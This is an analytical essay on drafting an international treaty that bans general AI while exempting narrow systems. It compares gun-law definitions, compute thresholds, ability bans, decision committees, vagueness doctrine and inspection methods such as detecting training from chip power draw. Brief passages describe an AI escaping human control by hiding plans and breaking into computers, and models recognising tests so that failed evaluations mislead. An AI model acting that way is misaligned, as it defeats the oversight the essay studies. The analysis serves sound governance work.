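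The comparison settles only cases where conversion is at least as easy as in the reference. Gorsuch acknowledged this and cited the paradox of the heap of sand, which also makes "a few tasks" hard to define. Some kits lack essential parts or need special skills, and at some point a kit is too incomplete to be a weapon. The Court left open where that point lies, for future cases. A treaty could reduce the uncertainty by adding a second reference, a conversion that definitely counts as significant, such as replacing AlphaFold's network with a language model. Disputes would then be limited to systems whose conversion falls between the two.

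A comparison with a reference conversion would also stay meaningful for longer than a fixed number. The Court noted that in 1968 the equipment for making a gun at home was too expensive for most people, and that 3D printing and stronger plastics have since changed this. As the tools improved, "readily" covered more objects without Congress amending the law. If a treaty named only the task and inspectors repeated both conversions with current tools, better AI agents would shorten both times. The parties would still need to review the reference conversion, because one that had become trivial would no longer exclude much.

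Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that an unfinished frame was not a frame, because Congress had attached the words about conversion to "weapon" but not to "frame or receiver". The majority disagreed, but drafters should take the argument seriously because another court could accept it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act may be open to the same argument, since it bans self-modification but seems to have lost its clause about easy modification. A developer's lawyer could say that Congress had left the clause out on purpose.

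### Is a list of factors too vague?

On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held the same ATF rule unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had decided only whether the agency had exceeded its powers (The Daily Record, *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules*, 2026), so the constitutional questions were still open. O'Connor held that the rule violated the right to bear arms, which has no bearing on AI, and that it was too vague. He wrote, as quoted by The Center Square, that the decision about when metal or plastic may readily become a frame or receiver "is left to the subjective determination of the ATF".

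Defense Distributed (2025), the company that brought the case, argued that the list of factors fails because it contains no specific measurements. ATF (2024) takes the opposite view, noting that courts have repeatedly upheld "readily" in the machine-gun definition against the same complaint, in one case as early as 1973.

The ruling is fairly weak evidence that such lists can't work. It comes from one trial judge, and the Supreme Court had overturned that judge's earlier decision against the rule. *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions* (Clements, 2026) reports that the injunction protects only the plaintiffs, so everybody else must still obey the rule. But O'Connor identified a real fault. The ATF has eight factors with no weights and no pass mark, and it may consider others too. A seller whose kit takes 20 minutes but needs an expensive machine can't tell in advance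 whether the rule covers it.

American courts would apply the same vagueness doctrine to any criminal law implementing an AI treaty, so drafters should expect this challenge. Reference conversions would help, because a developer could try the reference and its own system and compare the results. A binding decision before training begins would help more. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion in the Supreme Court case concerned another protection, the state of mind prosecutors must prove. An engineer who knew that a model was readily convertible has much less reason to complain about vagueness than one who guessed wrong.

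The dispute also shows the risk of leaving a definition to national regulators. The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule* reports that the Justice Department decided to keep the rule's definition of a frame or receiver, which angered gun-rights groups. One of their lawyers complained that the next administration is free to scrap a rule its predecessor adopted. If a treaty left the definition of "readily" to each country's agency, any government could loosen it without formally leaving the treaty.

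### Features that makers could remove

Congress used a different method in the federal assault weapons ban, which lasted from 1994 to 2004. It banned 19 guns by name. It also banned any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a prominent pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor (or a threaded barrel that could take one), and a grenade launcher.

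This was much clearer than "readily", because anyone could count the features on a rifle. But makers removed just enough features to comply. Colt sold a version of its AR-15 without the bayonet mount and flash suppressor. Intratec, whose TEC-9 pistol was on the list of banned guns, brought out a slightly altered model called the AB-10, short for "after ban". The new guns fired the same ammunition at the same rate as the old ones.

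A list of features works only if removing a feature also removes the danger. If a treaty identified general AI by its chat window or type of network, developers would change those features and keep the abilities. The limits on inputs and outputs in a closed list of tasks would be harder to get round. American import rules still use a list like the one from 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *ATF’s Proposed Rules for Firearms Imports* mentions folding stocks, protruding pistol grips and threaded barrels among the signs that a gun is not for sport.

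Precise wording about how a device works can also fail. Federal law defines a machine gun as one that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock uses recoil to reset the trigger repeatedly, so the rifle fires very fast but the trigger still moves for every shot. The ATF classed bump stocks as machine guns in 2018, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the definition didn't cover them.

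The 1994 ban also prohibited new magazines that held more than ten rounds or could be readily converted to do so. This limit was harder to design around because it directly restricted how many rounds a shooter could fire before reloading. But the ban left millions of existing magazines legal. An AI treaty would have a worse version of this problem with open models that people had already downloaded, because copies of a model don't eventually wear out as magazines do.

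### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most of these rules depend on a physical quantity, such as calibre or weight, or on a trial of a finished object. Software has no such quantity to measure, and people can change it out of sight. Japan could not have changed the Mogami's turrets overnight, and a cruiser in a dockyard is hard to hide for months. But a fine-tuning run looks much like any other job on a server, and a developer could convert a system, use it, and restore the approved version before the inspectors arrived.

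Copying makes a bigger difference to the meaning of "readily". Every buyer of the pistol kit needs tools and 21 minutes to finish it, which comes to 3,500 hours of work for 10,000 buyers. Only one person has to convert an open AI model into a general one, because others can download the result. The ATF sensibly tested the kit on a beginner, since every buyer has to do the work. An AI inspector should instead ask how hard the conversion would be for the most skilled group likely to try it, since everyone else can use what that group produces.

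The best answer to these objections is that a list of factors doesn't require a physical quantity. Time, expertise and expense mean the same for a model as for a gun. The Gemma retraining experiment closely resembled the ATF's trial, with fixed equipment, a time limit and a test at the end. Copying even helps inspectors, because they can try a hundred different conversions on separate copies without damaging the original.

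This answer seems right about measuring the effort of a conversion, although it does not help detect a secret one. It also sacrifices some certainty. Finke observes, about the conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, that making a condition easier to verify generally makes it less accurate. The weapons rules show the same trade-off. A naval inspector could measure a gun's calibre exactly, but could not tell from it what the Mogami class would become. "Readily converted" describes the danger much better, but two courts have had to consider what it means.

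The ATF's examiner knows that a conversion is finished when the gun fires. An inspector trying to make a narrow AI system general has no such signal, and would have to test the system on a wide range of tasks after each attempt. Even with a perfect measure of effort, therefore, the redesign condition can't work without a test of generality.

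## Could a treaty limit computing power or dangerous abilities instead?

A treaty could avoid testing for generality by limiting training compute or dangerous abilities instead. Most drafters choose compute, because inspectors can check how many operations a training run is planned to use before the system exists. Others would ban particular abilities, such as automating AI research, even in systems that can do few other tasks.

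### Limits on training compute

Even supporters of limiting compute see it as a second choice. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as "an available proxy". The agreement they wrote for MIRI has five rules.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
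| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Training a model | Below 10²² | No restriction |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ | Ban |
| Keeping chips outside monitored sites | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Ban |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is slightly below the training compute of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues thought models under the limit would be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted a margin for better methods. The limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the models that anyone can download, but they can try to prevent large modifications to them.

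The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. On MIRI's assumptions, that many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A lower chip limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because inspectors may already struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

These figures leave a gap. In a year, the owner of 16 H100s could put an old model through fifty training runs of just under 10²² operations each without having to report any of them. The total would be about 5 × 10²³ operations, five times the limit on further training. The agency could close the gap by adding linked runs together, but it would still miss fine-tuning that uses little compute. Ten hours on one H100, the amount allotted for retraining Gemma, comes to less than 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Barnett and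 Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, acknowledge that if fine-tuning can make a model dangerous, the limit has to be low.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also sets the ban at 10²⁴ operations, and would regulate everything above 10²¹. The ban covers possession and use as well as training, so it would shut down the leading models already in service. The draft defines an operation as one on 32-bit numbers, which is a mistake. Companies mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a lawyer could argue that hardly any of that work counts. MIRI's agreement avoids this problem by counting operations in any format.

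Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, although some would trigger oversight and others a ban. The treaty they propose would let government AI safety institutes set the threshold. Compute would be only an "initial filter" for choosing which models to audit, and governments would have to pause a project if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable. This is more flexible than a fixed ban, but it postpones the hardest decision until after governments have signed.

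### Where compute gives the wrong answer

A large training run can produce a narrow system. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins and predicts their structure and function. According to the developers' paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is 7 percent more than MIRI's agreement allows.

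Evo 2, which predicts and writes DNA, is further over the limit. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report training 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, that is

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

FMAI Hub's *Evo 2* similarly puts Evo 2's training compute at about twice ESM3's and 150 times AlphaFold's. That implies AlphaFold took roughly 1.5 × 10²² operations, so anyone training a similar model would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors.

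The lower threshold in Miotti and Wasil's treaty would cover much smaller models. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that training a protein model with 150 million parameters took between 9 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, right at the level where the treaty begins to regulate AI as dangerous.

A compute limit also misses some general models. Gemma-3-4B took 9.6 × 10²² operations to train, about a tenth of MIRI's limit, but it is weak. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, is stronger. It uses only about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, still under the limit. By Alibaba's figures, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at competition mathematics and programming. Alibaba trained it partly on the output of larger models, and MIRI's definition of a training run doesn't count the compute a larger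 model uses to produce examples.

| Model | Abilities | Approximate training compute | Training a similar model under MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, smallest version | Proteins | 6.5 × 10²¹ | Unrestricted |
| AlphaFold | Protein structures | 1.5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Gemma-3-4B | General but weak | 9.6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General | 7 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
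| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |

The figure for the smallest ESM3 is a rough calculation that assumes one pass through the training data. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to this version, but the developers' paper gives that number for the largest. The difference matters because anyone can download the smallest version, while EvolutionaryScale keeps the larger ones on its own servers behind safety filters. The agreement would ban the largest version and leave the smallest unrestricted.

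A treaty could set a lower computing limit for models trained on biological data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold for such models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers had to report models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. A treaty limit of 10²³ operations would cover the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models, but not the smallest ESM3 model. A developer could add enough ordinary text to the training data to argue that it was no longer primarily biological.

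### How a fixed limit loosens

Better training methods make a fixed limit more permissive every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in just over two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match what a run of 10²⁵ can do today. MIRI based its limit on a judgment about the methods of mid-2025, and keeping the limit equally cautious would have required lowering it to about 2.3 × 10²³ by December 2026.

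There is less room to lower the chip limit. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work that once took sixteen. If the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring them all would be feasible or desirable. Their agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimates that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Under MIRI's agreement, the agency's director could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Miotti and Wasil propose a review at least once a year, which could be too slow after a jump of that size.

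A factor of three a year is also at the low end of the estimates, which go up to about 60. Even at a factor of nine, a tenfold margin would last about one year instead of two. A ban on research wouldn't undo methods that companies had already discovered and kept secret, so drafters should base the limit on the best private methods they can learn about.

### Exempting narrow training

Because the compute limit would ban some useful narrow models, MIRI's agreement lets the agency make exceptions. The agency may authorise training above 10²⁴ operations for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. MIRI's *Summary* describes these exceptions as specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes".

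The agreement doesn't define "narrow", so the agency would still have to separate narrow AI from general AI. Suppose a company wants to use 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a medical model on journals, textbooks and patients' records. The model would be meant for medicine, but it would also learn to read and reason in English, and at that scale it might be able to do most of what DeepSeek-V3 does. The agency would have to decide how many tasks are too many and how easily someone could redirect the model to other tasks.

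The compute limit still makes the question much easier to manage. Only developers who exceed 10²⁴ operations need the exemption, so the agency might have dozens of cases to judge instead of thousands. It could then test each model thoroughly and refuse doubtful applications without affecting most makers of narrow tools.

The restrictions on research lack this advantage because they apply at any scale. The agreement permits work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues developed a new network design for long DNA sequences, which they report runs up to three times as fast as a well-optimised transformer on sequences of a million tokens. If the design also worked on English, a genetics project would have made general AI cheaper to train. Reviewers would have to judge where else a method might be useful, which is harder than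 judging what one model can do.

### Banning named abilities

A ban on dangerous abilities would apply to systems like the smallest ESM3 if they had one of those abilities, regardless of training compute. The lawyer who argued in 2025 that outcome-based bans come too late wanted drafters to copy nuclear agreements, which restrict measurable steps towards a bomb. The lawyer's examples for AI were autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running), gathering resources on a large scale, and systematic deception. A developer would be liable as soon as its system had such an ability, even if the system had not harmed anyone. The lawyer expected that without a precise list, policymakers would fall back on compute limits and companies would design around them.

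Several people disagreed in replies to the lawyer's post. One pointed out that most proposals already rely on limits on compute or chips, and the lawyer conceded that the post's criticism applied mainly to campaign language. Another thought a slogan could leave the details to the eventual law, as it had in the campaign against assault weapons.

Other replies defended vague rules. A lawyer in Tokyo described how Japan's tax authority leaves some limits unclear and acts against companies that exploit loopholes, but also publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions. Another commenter wanted the great powers to list forbidden activities and add that any unlisted way of building superintelligence is also forbidden. Such a clause would help against a company with clever lawyers, but it would be harder to apply between rival states, because the United States and China would each suspect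 the other of interpreting it generously for its own companies.

A more promising suggestion was to treat every system as AGI unless its developer could verify that it was incapable. Someone objected that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. The reply was that simple facts can rule out harmless objects, since anything lighter than a kilogram is below the smallest critical mass (the amount needed for a chain reaction). Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AGI, but a low compute threshold could serve the same purpose. MIRI's 10²² limit already works this way, although the agency would have to lower it as methods improved.

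Inspectors could also test for some named abilities more easily than others. Autonomous replication is fairly clear, because a copy either runs on a new computer without human help or doesn't. Automating AI research is a matter of degree, so a ban would again need a number or a word like "significant". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses "greatly accelerate".

Scholefield and colleagues warn that testing is immature even for a clearly defined ability. Small changes in a prompt can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. Answering biology questions correctly, for example, doesn't prove that a model could help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests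 more direct evidence, such as a randomised trial comparing beginners with and without the model's help. A failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, which inspectors can no longer assume now that models show signs of recognising tests.

An ability test also can't be run until there is a system to test. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty partly solves this by combining the two approaches. Projects above a compute threshold need audits, and evaluators test each model at intervals during training. This seems better than either approach alone, provided the dangerous models are above the threshold.

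### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes full AGI as a system that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or better. Aguirre would regulate the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, with the strictest rules for systems strong in all three. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one area but has no autonomy. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. An ordinary chatbot is general but mostly acts only when instructed.

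This approach would help with the medical model that reads English. Its generality might be hard to judge, but if it only answered doctors' questions, its low autonomy would put it under lighter rules. The agency would need to decide exactly how general a system was only if it was also capable and autonomous.

Autonomy is easy to add to a model. A programmer can put a chatbot in a loop that feeds its answers back to it, gives it tools and tells it to continue until it finishes the job. Inspectors would therefore have to judge a model with the best available scaffolding of this kind. Many chatbots would then count as autonomous, and the medical model might lose its advantage.

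Requiring all three properties also gives a developer three ways to avoid the strictest rules. It could keep a model slightly below the threshold for autonomy, for example by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Aguirre presents the categories as points on continuous scales, so a treaty would need a threshold on each. Still, the combination describes the danger of losing control better than breadth alone does, and it is probably a better guide for inspectors than a count of tasks.

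### Dangerous narrow systems

All these rules on breadth could miss a narrow system that is dangerous in its own field. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, starting with intent and ending with the agent's release. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. Under Aguirre's approach, ESM3 would be strong only in intelligence, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that it also appears to fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

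A tool can matter without carrying out the whole attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each of the seven steps. The chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 percent. If a tool raises the chance to 75 percent for four steps, the total becomes

0.75⁴ × 0.5³ ≈ 4 percent

which is five times as high. Real steps aren't independent, and the ratings for ESM3 are the researchers' own judgments, not the results of a trial. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. The danger is plausible enough to regulate, but the evidence for it is thin.

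Supporters of a ban on general AI can reply that the ban has a different purpose. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most AI catastrophes, including misuse, but might never recover from losing control to a superintelligence. A system would need a broad range of abilities to stay out of human control, because people would try to stop it. It might have to hide its plans, break into computers, obtain money and persuade people to help. ESM3 just produces a protein when someone requests one, and governments can deal with that person by restricting access to the model and screening orders for DNA.

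This reply is convincing for biological tools but much weaker for AI research. A system that could only design and train better AI would be narrow by most measures, but the AI it built could be general. If the treaty exempted such a system, a developer could use it to build the general AI that the treaty forbids.

MIRI's agreement restricts AI research whether people or AI do it, but its chip monitoring is mainly meant to detect training. Scher and colleagues say that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments must also control the use of existing models. In August 2025 they thought models were not obviously capable enough to require this. By November 2026, METR was attributing most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research, so AI has probably reached that point. A treaty written now should deny the narrow exemption to systems that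 design or train other AI. It would also need some way to check what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run.

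## Who would decide borderline cases, and what could inspectors check?

No wording will settle every case in advance, so a treaty also needs someone to decide the borderline ones. A trusted decision-maker can make a loose definition workable, as courts do with "reasonable care". Under an AI treaty, though, developers need a decision before they start training, and governments that distrust each other have to accept it.

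### A committee in place of a definition

The model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would create a Research Controls division, with a representative from every party, to decide borderline cases. *Article VIII* restricts five kinds of research: better ways of making the most advanced models, training methods that work across many sites or on consumer hardware, forms of AI other than machine learning, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. The division would class each restricted activity as either controlled (legal but monitored) or banned. It would also answer questions about the boundaries and could move them if conditions changed or if a researcher, an organisation or a government asked.

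Scher and colleagues include a similar division in MIRI's agreement, which lists drug discovery among the specific applications researchers may keep working on. They compare the division to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency that makes everyday decisions about which nuclear information is secret.

Changing the categories would be much easier than amending the treaty. Under *Article XIV* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a simple majority of the Executive Council can approve new definitions and new methods of implementation. Changing an article's purpose requires an amendment. A third of the parties must agree to consider it, and every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

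The quick route is useful because categories become outdated. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of AlphaGo, a leading system of 2016, whose development doesn't fit neatly into the stages companies now use to build models. But governments could disagree about what counts as a change of definition. If the council voted to treat large protein models as frontier models, a country with a big drug industry would probably call that a change of purpose and demand a veto.

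When MIRI's Technical Governance Team posted the agreement on LessWrong in November 2025, one reader summarised this part as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research, which the treaty then bans. A team member replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on them. By September 2026, the team's *MIRI TGT Blog* listed several new posts on monitoring chips, but none with a title about the research categories.

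The reader also suggested some rules for the committee, calling them bad ideas that might prompt better ones. One would require a developer to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and would reject "predicting text" as too broad. A committee could apply the task condition in this form. Another would ban any system that other researchers could copy into a different field and use successfully there. This resembles the redesign condition, but the committee would have to apply it to the trained model rather than the system's design. The transformer design works for both chatbots and proteins, so a rule applied to designs would ban ESM3 along with ChatGPT.

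The reader's larger worry was that a committee under heavy pressure to allow more could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. The treaty would be vulnerable to this because outsiders would struggle to tell a committee that approves everything from one that has found no reason to refuse anything.

### Asking first

Developers could accept an uncertain boundary if they could ask about it before spending money. In the comments on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the lawyer in Tokyo recommended Japan's tax authority as a model. The authority publishes answers to companies' questions and generally follows them, although they aren't binding. It judges each case on all the circumstances.

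The post's author was doubtful and asked whether this meant deciding each case subjectively after the event. The author also feared that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The commenter replied that any global treaty needs the power to catch such moves.

Non-binding answers suit tax better than AI, because a company that guessed wrong can pay the tax later, while an AI developer needs an answer it can rely on. A better model for AI is the American private letter ruling, which the tax service must honor for the taxpayer who requested it, provided that the taxpayer described the facts accurately. An AI ruling could similarly cover only the system in the application. It should also expire, perhaps after a year, because better tools keep making systems easier to convert.

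Publishing the rulings, with trade secrets removed, would gradually give the new treaty a body of past cases like the one courts rely on. It would also show every developer exactly how close to the line others had got. Publication is probably still worthwhile, because secret rulings would make it very hard for China to see whether the committee had favoured American companies, or for the United States to see whether it had favoured Chinese ones.

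### A body that can widen the ban

Governments may refuse to sign a treaty if a committee can later forbid things that were legal when they joined. Finke expects that states would be less likely to join an AI treaty if an expert council decided when to relax it, because they would see the council's judgement as a limit on their sovereignty. A council that could tighten the treaty would be even harder to accept. States can also leave, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. An AI committee that needed the United States and China to stay would have a strong reason to be lenient with both.

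A new definition might also have no legal force inside a country until its own government adopted it. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, had made after the United States ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. A two-thirds majority of the parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already covered, and the decision binds all parties. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each state can decline to ratify. An AI committee could similarly tighten a limit within a category the treaty already named, such as text models, but would need every government's consent to add a category.

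Under international law, parties are also supposed to read a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words and its purpose, but rivals don't always do so. The 1972 missile-defence treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had something like a redesign condition. It prohibited them from giving air-defence missiles the ability to stop long-range nuclear missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode". A joint commission met in private to settle doubts, and in 1978 it agreed what counted as such a test. But in 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences, and the Soviet government rejected it. The commission could clarify a technical term while both sides wanted the treaty to work, but it could not stop one side from reinterpreting the treaty when it wanted a new weapon.

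Voting rules can't remove this problem. If a majority can change a definition, the United States or China might lose the vote and ignore the result. If both must agree, either can block a change and keep the old categories in force while AI methods improve.

### Fair notice

Discretion over borderline cases is harder to defend when violators can go to prison. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts refuse to enforce a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or that is so vague it invites arbitrary enforcement. The most useful case for drafters is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015).

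Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted criminal, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. A judge gave him fifteen because he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony", one of them for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The law's definition covered burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

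Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six justices, found two uncertainties in the added words. A judge had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk, then decide how much risk was enough. Scalia thought each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but together they left judges guessing. The Court had failed to find a workable standard in four earlier cases on the clause, and it treated that failure as further evidence of vagueness.

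If a ban exempted systems that did only "a few" tasks and needed "significant" redesign to do others, a court would have to decide how to count tasks and how many are "a few", then how to measure redesign and how much is "significant".

A vague ban could fail in court even though everybody agrees that the leading language models are general. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that it struck down an old law against charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. Adding examples can make the wording less clear. Justice Scalia thought that "shades of red" was clear enough by itself but became confusing at the end of a list that included navy blue. A law that exempted "chess, protein folding, translation and other narrow tasks" would have the same fault, because a model that translates well may be general.

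The Court did not doubt laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A task condition can likewise rest on real facts if inspectors test the actual system. The redesign condition is more open to challenge because, like the imagined burglary, the redesign may never have happened. If the law required a trial conversion, as in the ATF's test of the pistol kit, the court could judge what happened in that trial.

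Advance rulings would help too. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops that sold drug accessories, and noted that a business can often clear up a regulation's meaning by asking the authorities. A legislature could go further by defining the offence as training a system above a set size without a ruling, or breaking the ruling's terms. The vague words would then affect only the decision to grant an exemption, and an engineer could avoid prison without knowing what "significant" means. Any change to the definition should take effect after a notice period, so that nobody becomes a criminal without warning.

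### Who has to prove it?

The committee also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the burden of proof depends on the case. If inspectors can't get enough assurance about what a set of declared chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off. For a suspected secret site, the accuser bears the burden. An inspection there requires credible information and a consensus of the Executive Council, and a country need not accept more than 20 a year. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own site.

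The burden of proof can decide a case even when inspectors have a numerical test. Suppose a test uses 100 tasks drawn from a large pool, and the treaty limit is a 20 percent pass rate. If the developer has to show with 95 percent confidence that the system's true pass rate is below the limit, the system can pass at most 13 tasks. If the inspectors have to show with the same confidence that the rate is above the limit, the system must pass at least 28.

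| Tasks passed out of 100 | Developer must prove the system narrow | Simple limit of 20 | Inspectors must prove it general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 14 to 20 | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 21 to 27 | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| 28 or more | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The commenter who wanted to treat every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable suggested three ways for a developer to meet that burden of proof. The developer could train the system only on data too narrow to be dangerous, such as protein structures. It could keep reinforcement learning below a set amount of compute, if the model reasoned in readable text. Or it could get explicit approval from a single governing body, which would also review researchers' opinions. For a new kind of design, the developer would first train small versions and use them to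 predict the size at which the system might become dangerous.

American law has used a similar default for nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment it existed, unless a commission decided publication was safe. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case.

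It seems better to make developers prove that their system is narrow if they want an exemption from a ban, because they have the data and the code and can choose a design that is easy to prove narrow. However, proving that a system can't do something is difficult, a university laboratory may be unable to afford the attempt, and people can die when a medicine is delayed. When a country is accused of a violation, the accuser should carry the burden of proof, because no country can prove that it has no secret data centre. Prosecutors should also carry it in a criminal trial, though it would be light if they only had to show that the defendant had no ruling that the system was exempt.

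### What an inspection could reveal

Inspectors could examine six things, and few of them bear equally on both conditions for narrow AI.

| What inspectors examine | Evidence about breadth of tasks | Evidence about ease of redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Strong if the data covers one subject and contains no prose, weak otherwise | Moderate; shows which abilities a conversion would have to build from nothing |
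| Code | Weak | Moderate; may show preparations for conversion |
| List of approved methods | Hardly any | Some; keeps developers to methods whose effects inspectors know |
| Chip use | Hardly any | Strong for retraining, none for new instructions |
| Staff interviews | Some; staff know what they have tried | Some; staff know about plans and stored copies |
| Finished model | Strong, though low scores are less reliable | Strong, if inspectors attempt a conversion |

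Training data alone can settle an easy case like AlphaFold's, but inspectors would have to confirm that the developer used the data it declared. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes one way to do this. The developer gives inspectors enough information to repeat a small part of the training on other chips. If the results match, the whole declaration is probably accurate.

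Code is less informative about breadth because much the same program can train a chatbot or a protein model, depending on the data. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to confirm that medium-sized training runs use only methods from an approved list, and would treat a new method as evidence of forbidden research. That should slow the hidden progress that makes systems easier to convert. But it would not reliably separate general AI from narrow AI, because a developer could train a very general model with only approved methods, and a genetics team that invented a better network for DNA would be suspected of forbidden research.

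Researchers made good progress in 2026 on checking how chips are used. A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers users' requests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Software that had learned only the patterns of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Without one, it can miss training without any warning. Kimpson also summarises two other studies from 2026, which identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy.

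A power meter outside the building would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. Using simulated power data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) detected this rhythm in at least 96 percent of runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

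Simply counting the chips in a job is less promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as low because a state could split a large job into several small ones.

These methods distinguish training from other uses of a chip. Inspectors couldn't use them to determine whether the model in training was narrow, since a protein model and a chatbot go through much the same training cycle. They would be useful for a narrow exemption because they could reveal when somebody retrains an approved system, though they can't detect a new instruction or better scaffolding.

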